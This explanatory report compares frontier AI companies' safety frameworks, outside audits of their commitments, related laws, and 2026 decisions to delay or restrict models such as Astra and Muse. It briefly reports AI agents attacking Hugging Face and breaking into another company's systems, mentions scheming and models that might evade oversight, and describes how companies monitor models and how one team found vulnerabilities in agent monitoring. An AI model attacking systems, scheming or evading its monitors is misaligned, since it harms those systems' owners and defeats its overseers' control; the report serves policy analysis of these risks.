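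Staff then compare the results with the framework's thresholds. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), there are four kinds of model that call for stronger safeguards:

- a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage;
- a model that could replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team needs to develop new weapons of this kind;
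- a model with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
- a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in sensitive fields, starting with AI itself.

A model can reach the fourth threshold in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly because of automation, so that two years of progress happen in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold, and at double the pace it would grow 81-fold.

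Anthropic clarified in July that the second test concerns the actual pace of progress. If automation doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, the pace would not change and the model would not meet the test. Anthropic argues that such a trend might well continue without speeding up. But under this definition, AI could be doing much of the company's research before the threshold applied.

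Test results often leave a company unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, for example, its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

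When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it acted as if the model had reached the threshold for stronger protection against biological weapons, and applied a set of safeguards that it calls ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also controls which trusted users may work without the classifiers, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and protects the model's weights from theft.

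Anthropic's threshold for AI research at that time was the ability to fully automate the work of one of its entry-level, remote-only researchers. The company judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged in the system card that confidently ruling out that it had was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than the previous one.

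OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

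Once staff have chosen the safeguards, they have to explain in writing why these are enough. OpenAI prepares one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. In a full safety case, the company would state a claim, such as that an untrained person can't use the model to make a weapon, and support it with evidence about the model's knowledge, the classifiers and the security of the weights. A reviewer could then challenge each part. OpenAI treats safety cases for training as an "aspirational north star", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

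At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and top management decides.

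Outside reviews often happen after the decision. Under its policy, Anthropic sends reviewers the Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments can therefore appear more than a month after executives have approved a plan, though Anthropic hopes eventually to complete these reviews before the board considers a report. The policy requires a review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review. METR has employee-like access, which is more than these rules require.

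Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model, and every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report covering several models, including some not released to the public. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

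After release, staff monitor how people use the model and repair safeguards that fail. OpenAI now does similar work much earlier. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes the controls it uses at each stage. The company uses sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, then tests alignment and monitors the model closely during internal deployment. It adds protection against misuse when customers get access.

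According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring uses classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use, so a company that spends $100 million on computing for those models pays about $20 million more than a rival that doesn't monitor.

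### How the frameworks differ

The two most detailed frameworks differ in the dangers they cover and in how firmly they require the company to stop.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Internal deployment | Risk Reports include internal models that add significant risk | Safeguards required during development at Critical |
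| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the Trust | Top management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Is a stop required? | Only in two situations that depend on rivals; otherwise optional | Yes, until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Who may waive it? | The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust | The company can adjust requirements if a rival releases an unprotected system |
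| Do outsiders check? | An annual review of procedure; a full review of Risk Reports in limited cases | At the company's discretion |

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cybersecurity. Earlier editions mentioned it as a capability under assessment, and Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic dropped it because it thought cyberattacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Amodei's September warning about a botnet is hard to reconcile with that view. The sabotage threshold would cover some AI systems that attack computers on their own initiative, but a person using Claude to attack a power grid doesn't fit any of the four categories well.

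OpenAI's requirement to stop looks firmer than Anthropic's, but how firm it is depends on what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published soon after the 2025 revision, objected that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it was vague about how sure the company had to be. The commentary also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The company was still developing much of that response when Astra approached the threshold in August 2026.

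Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published frameworks in 2025, and may have changed them since. Google DeepMind's covered misuse, automated AI research and loss of control. Before the general release of a model that had reached a threshold, an internal governance body had to find the safety case adequate, and the company extended such reviews to some large internal deployments. Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and was more explicit about stopping. Meta promised to withhold a model that reached its "high" threshold and to stop developing one that reached its "critical" threshold. xAI's framework used numbers, including a limit on dishonesty of fewer than one in two answers on a public test. Outsiders can easily check this limit, but a model could meet it while lying in almost half its answers.

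### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. An earlier edition allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough from the policy's thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed that pledge.

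Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, they would determine how fast AI develops, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The competition models describe the same problem. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

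In announcing the new policy, Anthropic also said that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade governments and rivals that a threshold mattered, and that politicians had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that found that stopping priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

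In place of the pledge, Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment and other safety work. The company grades its own progress and doesn't regard the goals as hard commitments. By April it had reached two of them, launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on its data retention policies. It has also kept the ASL-3 safeguards and promises to maintain them whatever its rivals do. But the old policy would have required the company, at a later stage, to protect model weights against theft by states, and Anthropic now presents that protection as a recommendation for the whole industry.

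Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change. They argue that the pledge made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that a pause might have shocked other companies and governments into acting. They think a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release would have much less effect. They also worry that companies which copied Anthropic's original policy will copy its retreat from the pledge without adding the reports.

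Some of Anthropic's supporters had also believed that the pledge was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The original exception was much narrower than the one he describes. In 2023 it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later, Anthropic broadened it to cover any developer about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky concedes that it had been easy to think the promise was firmer.

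Williams and Freund eventually came to a more favourable view, because they think an honest account of the limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. This is persuasive about the old pledge, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't make smaller promises in its place. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum safety budget or number of safety staff, and a rule that the board must approve any model above a certain level, neither of which would depend much on what rivals do.

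The old policy's effect inside the company is another reason to regret its loss. Anthropic says that it developed more accurate classifiers because it had to meet the ASL-3 standard, and that making safeguards a condition for launch helped staff make faster progress. It hopes published goals will create the same pressure. They may, but a team that misses a goal can still launch its model. Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic was doing too little to promote regulation is somewhat weaker since Amodei outlined his legislation in November.

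In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The July version of its policy states that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy doesn't require this.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

The July policy still includes promises that take effect under particular competitive conditions:

- If Anthropic has a model above the threshold for automated research, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
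- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay as needed until its own precautions match theirs.
- If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these Anthropic commitments covers a close race in which one serious competitor is careless. Supporters of a shared slowdown most fear that companies will cut corners in such a race, and it is also where Anthropic has promised least. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that others would create the danger anyway, its board and the Trust must approve the decision to continue. Anthropic must also publish an analysis of its competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to obtain regulation.

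OpenAI's requirements apply by default, but a clause lets it relax them after a rival releases a less protected model. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it first appeared.

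The two policies therefore require different things when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is most of the time. OpenAI must keep its safeguards until it has confirmed that the risks have changed, while Anthropic isn't bound to delay until it has strong evidence that it is ahead or that its competitors are careful. If every company adopted Anthropic's rule and none could see what the others were doing internally, none would have to wait, even if all were willing to. Embedded evaluators could provide the evidence these promises depend on.

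The argument that a rival has already created the danger is stronger for misuse than for accidents inside a laboratory. If criminals can already use one company's unprotected model to write malicious software, another company that weakens an equivalent safeguard may add little harm. But if two careless laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does so is 19 percent. The second laboratory adds 9 percentage points, nearly as much as it would by itself. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor reason for a company to relax controls on its own training and internal use of models.

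In 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. That same year, Meta counted a threshold as reached only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta's wording has a similar effect to OpenAI's clause, because Meta's model is no longer unique once a competitor releases one with the same dangerous ability.

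It isn't yet known whether OpenAI's clause will survive the revision of its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and early tests had suggested that Astra might reach Critical. Much of the framework dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and OpenAI wanted to apply safeguards earlier in development. In late September it was still working out how to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so the 2025 wording apparently remained in place at least until then.

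### The case for leaving the decision to the company

The company that builds a model usually knows the most about it. Its staff can examine the training data, compare unfinished versions, and read records of how employees use the model. OpenAI's monitoring classifiers analyze the model's internal activity, which an outsider with ordinary access can't see. A government could demand this information, but it would need people who understand it and systems to keep it secure.

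A company can act in days. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and extended its monitoring rule to all of the model's tool use. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and related announcements described stronger isolation, tighter network restrictions and other changes. By 1 September the company had run enough further tests to rate the model Critical. Few legislatures could have passed a law in that time, and rivals acting together would first have had to agree on a response.

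A company that chooses its own safeguards can fit them closely to its product. Anthropic can block dangerous biology for the public while lifting some of the restrictions for trusted researchers. OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra and other cyber-related work. It also moved safety research into the more secure environments first, whereas a general halt would have stopped that research too.

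One company's policy can also spread to others without an agreement. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and some companies have added classifiers to guard against biological weapons. Legislators later drew on the same ideas. Zuckerberg's argument is strongest here, because companies acting on their own wrote policies in 2023, and no written policies came from the proposed six-month pause.

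The same freedom makes it easy for a company to change its policy. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, and some strengthened oversight, such as the Trust's new power to approve outside reviewers. But the company also redefined its threshold for automated research in February, April and July. It had good technical reasons, since nobody had written a workable definition before, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient for the company. A statute would be harder to weaken, though it would also take longer to correct.

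Moving quickly can also make releases less safe. The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. The people who know a model best also work for the company that will profit from its release. Independent evaluators can check their conclusions if the evaluators see the same information before the company decides.

### Promises that are now law

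Some of these practices are now legal requirements. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, notify the state of serious safety incidents, and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

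The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice explains how companies can comply. Companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable under criteria they set in advance. This comes close to a legal version of the pledge that Anthropic dropped, although each company still writes most of its own criteria. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

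Companies have written separate documents for these laws. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around human oversight. Anthropic's equivalent is its Frontier Compliance Framework. Companies can therefore keep their more ambitious promises in documents that courts may be less able to enforce.

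The penalties also differ. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. In the two-company example from the competition models, breaking an agreement gained a company $200 million, so a $1 million fine would do little to deter a breach without other consequences such as lawsuits and bad publicity. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. That would deter a breach worth $200 million if the authorities caught more than one in three such breaches and imposed the full fine.

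### Obligations and conduct

The frameworks set out what a company has promised, who must approve a decision, and which exceptions the company allows itself. That is useful to a court, a journalist or an employee who thinks managers have broken the rules. But a company can do more or less than it wrote down. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February but still delayed a training run later in the year. OpenAI already had rules for dangerous models when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

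A reader can't tell from a company's release policy how hard the testers looked for a dangerous ability, or whether an executive overruled them. A system card is more informative because it describes a particular model, but the company usually writes it after deciding to release that model and has no similar duty to describe the ones it abandoned. Outside reviewers can provide some of the missing information if they examine the company's judgments as well as its paperwork. The review that Anthropic commissions about once a year covers only whether it followed its main procedures, so the company could pass even if its conclusions about a model's safety were wrong.

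## Audits that score companies on their voluntary commitments

Companies write their own frameworks and system cards, so several outside research groups have tried to check whether they keep their commitments. OpenAI has received 83 percent from one group, 33 percent from another, 17 percent from a third and a C from a fourth. The groups graded different things, and the scores depended heavily on what each group accepted as evidence.

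### The promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 companies that had made the White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring news reports and leaks. A company got a point on a question only if they found enough evidence. Two of the researchers separately marked every company on every question, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 marks, and settled the rest with their colleagues. Two people answering at random would have agreed on about half, so many of the marks were judgement calls.

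The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. Apple came last with 13.

For example, Wang and colleagues scored the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws on two criteria, worth one point each. The first was whether the company had set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour. The second was whether its existing bug bounty program, which pays people for reporting security flaws, covered its AI systems. Salesforce says that its bug bounty program fulfils the promise, but the researchers could not find a statement that the program covered AI, so they gave Salesforce no points. Meta got one point out of two, or 50 percent, because its program did cover AI. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got both points. The average for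 this commitment was 34 percent.

Each question is worth a thirtieth of the total, or 3.3 percentage points. If Salesforce had published one sentence confirming that its program covered AI, its overall score could have risen from 50 to 53.3 percent without any change in what it paid for. Commitments with more questions also count for more. Seven questions cover what a company reports about its models and three cover how it protects their weights, so reporting is worth more than twice as many points as protecting weights.

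Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92 percent. Half of them got these points automatically because they don't make models that produce sound or images, but the other half averaged 84 percent. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps sell them. Every company also got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, since all 16 belonged to the same government consortium, but only seven got the point for joining a forum that shares information about risks. More companies seem to have kept the promises that were vague or took little effort.

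Companies scored lowest on average for protecting unreleased model weights from theft. The average is 17 percent if Palantir gets no points, as in Wang and colleagues' text, or 23 percent if it gets full marks, as in their tables. The same discrepancy puts Palantir's overall score at either 37 or 47 percent. A low mark for weight security may also reflect sensible secrecy, since describing defences in detail would help thieves. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites one study, evidently this one, as finding that companies have kept their promises unevenly and have done worst on weight security.

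Some companies have published accounts of how they kept their promises. Meta counts the material it releases about its models' abilities and limits as information sharing. The researchers credited that material under public reporting, and gave points for information sharing only when a company had shared something it had not already made public. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the steps it has taken, though they didn't accept every step as sufficient. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress. Six replied, and the magazine found more evidence of testing and watermarking than of information sharing.

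The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership itself earned companies a point, and the members are large developers that may have published more anyway, so the gap doesn't establish that companies behave better when they work together, as supporters of joint action might argue. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour, because a company that was already paying for bug reports in 2022 got the same credit as one that started because of its promise.

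### From the Seoul promise to written frameworks

The promise companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because a framework either exists or doesn't. When the deadline passed in February 2025, the watchdog The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had not published a framework in June 2026.

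*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published by then, ten of them by companies that signed at the summit. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria to compare each framework with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from zero, if the framework didn't mention it, to 100 percent for exemplary treatment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

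Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI (33), the Emirati company G42 (24), Meta (21) and Google DeepMind (20). Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational because the older industries have had decades to develop their methods. The low scores alone therefore don't show that companies are careless.

It is fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies already do. A framework that combined the best of what any company does on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median score. The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. There the combined framework would score 75 percent, and the median is 20 percent. For example, Anthropic scored 75 percent for having a senior executive in charge of risk, and no other company scored more than 25 percent.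 Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

Anthropic's rivals copied the idea of a framework, but few have adopted the parts that would make it harder for executives to overrule safety staff. The scores therefore only partly support Amodei's claim that good practice spreads through competition. They also fit poorly with Zuckerberg's view that every laboratory already has enough reason to be careful. A risk officer and an audit team cost little compared with training a frontier model, so a laboratory with enough reason to be careful would probably have both.

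All 12 frameworks scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and almost all scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet listed. Most also left the company free to decide whether to pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks without grading them and identifies nine elements they tend to share, including conditions for halting development. A framework can therefore contain such a condition and still score poorly with SaferAI if it commits the company only to considering a halt.

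SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The researchers disclose this, and their advice may simply have made the document better, but a company that consults its examiner has an advantage over one that doesn't. The scores given here describe late 2025, before SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. They cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which still contained the pause pledge.

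### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the most recent broad assessment in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the area grades.

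The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.66, a C+, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 boundary between a C and a C+. The institute's table lists that score as a C, but its text calls it a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The panel gave the leading companies their highest grades for sharing information, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their lowest grades were for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in that area, and six of the nine failed. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

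The experts found that none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial on its flagship model to measure how much the model helps people cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had offered to pay some of their outside testers.

The companies' main chance to reply was a 35-question survey on matters such as outside testing and whistleblower protection. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, and the other four did not. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit as well as the chance to correct the record.

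The Future of Life Institute also has a position in the dispute. It organised the 2023 pause letter, which Stuart Russell, one of the seven experts, signed. Another indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. Zuckerberg could run an extremely careful laboratory and still lose credit on this indicator for disagreeing with the institute. The effect on the total score is probably small, since this is one of ten indicators in one of six areas. The institute says openly that its purpose is to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

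### Why the same company gets different marks

An older scorecard, by AI Lab Watch (2025), focuses on how companies prepare for catastrophic risks. The table compares its results with those of the others. In the Google row, the White House mark is for Google as a whole, and the other three are for Google DeepMind.

| | White House promises (end of 2024) | Preparation for catastrophic risks (July 2025) | Written frameworks (2025) | Overall safety practice (June 2026) |
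|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 27% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 17% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 21% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 5% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 3% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not graded | 3% | 16% | F |

Microsoft's scores vary the most between audits. It did well on the White House promises, which include rewards for bug reports, watermarks and research on problems such as climate change, but AI Lab Watch gives no credit for most of these. A fifth of the total AI Lab Watch score depends on preventing scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, and no company scored above 8 percent in that category.

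AI Lab Watch ranks Google DeepMind above OpenAI mainly because Google DeepMind scored 56 percent for advancing safety research and OpenAI scored 37. That category makes up 14 percent of the total, so the difference accounts for 2.7 points of Google DeepMind's lead. SaferAI grades only the companies' frameworks and puts Google DeepMind 13 points behind OpenAI and one point behind Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's document describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen and makes firmer promises about monitoring, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". An earlier review by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had given Google DeepMind 75 percent and Meta 48, even though Google DeepMind had not yet published a framework.

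The groups agree that Anthropic is at or near the top, that xAI is well behind it, and that outsiders have too little power to check what companies do. But their assessments are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute took its questions about frameworks and much of the evidence from SaferAI, and part of its record of safety research from AI Lab Watch. All of the groups also rely heavily on what the companies publish.

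The audits handle missing information differently. Wang and colleagues gave no points for weight security when a company had published nothing about it. The Future of Life Institute left the subject out because companies rarely disclose how they protect their weights. It also acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are true. Stelling and colleagues warn that their method could underrate a careful company that writes little and overrate a careless one that promises a lot.

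An examiner with access to a company's systems can find things that no one could find by reading its public documents. Anthropic was first or second in every ranking in the table, but in March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents.

### What the marks reveal about release decisions

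None of the 30 questions about the White House commitments covers whether a company ever held back a model. This is a fair reading of the commitments, because the companies had not promised to hold models back, but it means a company could score 100 percent and release everything it built on schedule. Companies got a point for reporting the adversarial tests they used to decide whether a model was fit to release, regardless of what they decided. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got that point, and Google and Meta didn't.

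Another question comes closer, because it covers whether a company has given its trust and safety team enough resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection got the point, partly because they had made the team's assessments part of preparing to launch a model. OpenAI and Anthropic, which ranked first and second overall, did not.

The AI Safety Index includes more about release decisions, mostly in the experts' comments. The experts point out that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a launch its executives wanted, and that xAI has no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a release decision. OpenAI also disclosed in the survey that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". In that case, the testers could still have influenced the public release but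 were too late to influence internal deployment.

The experts also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Yet the grades barely reflect the change. Anthropic still has the highest framework grade, a B-, and Meta rose from sixth place overall to fourth. A company can offset a weaker pause pledge with better documents, more bug bounties and a completed survey, so a reader who sees only the overall grade could easily miss the change that matters most to a release decision.

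Another limitation is the audits' focus on flagship models. Wang and colleagues judged each company by its flagship at the end of 2024, and the Future of Life Institute graded risk assessment on current flagships. A cancelled model never becomes a flagship and usually has no system card, so this kind of restraint leaves auditors almost nothing to grade. The index also stopped collecting evidence before OpenAI paused training in the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run and Zuckerberg made the Muse delay public. A later edition could ask each company when it finished testing a model, who had the power to stop the launch, and whether the results changed the launch date, the safeguards or the list of customers.

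## Releases and training runs that companies held back

During 2026 Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed, limited or stopped work on at least one model, citing safety. None of them needed a competitor to agree first, so these decisions are the best evidence that a company can restrain itself. Companies held back models before this dispute began. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over about nine months, starting with a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text.

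### Models kept from the public

In July 2025 Altman indefinitely postponed OpenAI's new open-weight model for more safety checks because the company could not take it back after release, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*. OpenAI had already postponed it once. Aidan Clark, a vice-president for research, called the model phenomenal but said his team needed more time to perfect it. OpenAI published the weights in early August, less than a month later. The delay may have been for both safety checks and ordinary product work.

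In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model too capable at cyberattacks for general release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, so the company went further than its own rules required. Some outsiders still had a model that could attack computers, so the restriction's value depended on how well Anthropic chose them. The suspension of a later model, Claude Fable 5, was closer to a recall because customers already had access.

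Muse, the agent Zuckerberg offered as his example of restraint, had the longest known delay. Press accounts based on a Reuters report say Meta considered releasing it in April 2026. It launched about five months later, on 8 September, and employees reported failures during the first week. Zuckerberg published his post about the delay a week after the launch.

The failures make Muse a weaker example of a company waiting until its product was ready. They don't prove that Meta wasted the five months, since the April version may have been much worse. To judge the delay, an outsider would need Meta's results from the same tests in April and September.

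The hold also protected only the public. Meta's Muse AI broke into another company's systems during a security test on 5 August, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Customers were still waiting for the agent at that point.

### Astra and the model that followed it

OpenAI's decision on Astra is the clearest case of a written policy leading to a hold. After several days of internal testing, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day, 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required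 the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra was dangerous. If it had waited, work without the stricter controls could have continued for another three and a half weeks, until OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September.

The later tests supported the early decision. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert assessment, it produced an attack that got past a well-protected browser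 and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

OpenAI then released the model but held back its most advanced cybersecurity features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get them at first. OpenAI planned to extend them later to security professionals through a program called Daybreak Blue. The general rollout began on 3 September, according to AFP, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had not published an original launch date, so the delay may have been shorter than 27 days.

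It is harder to say how much safer the delay made Astra. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a nearly 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Other safeguards, such as classifiers, would then have to stop the attack.

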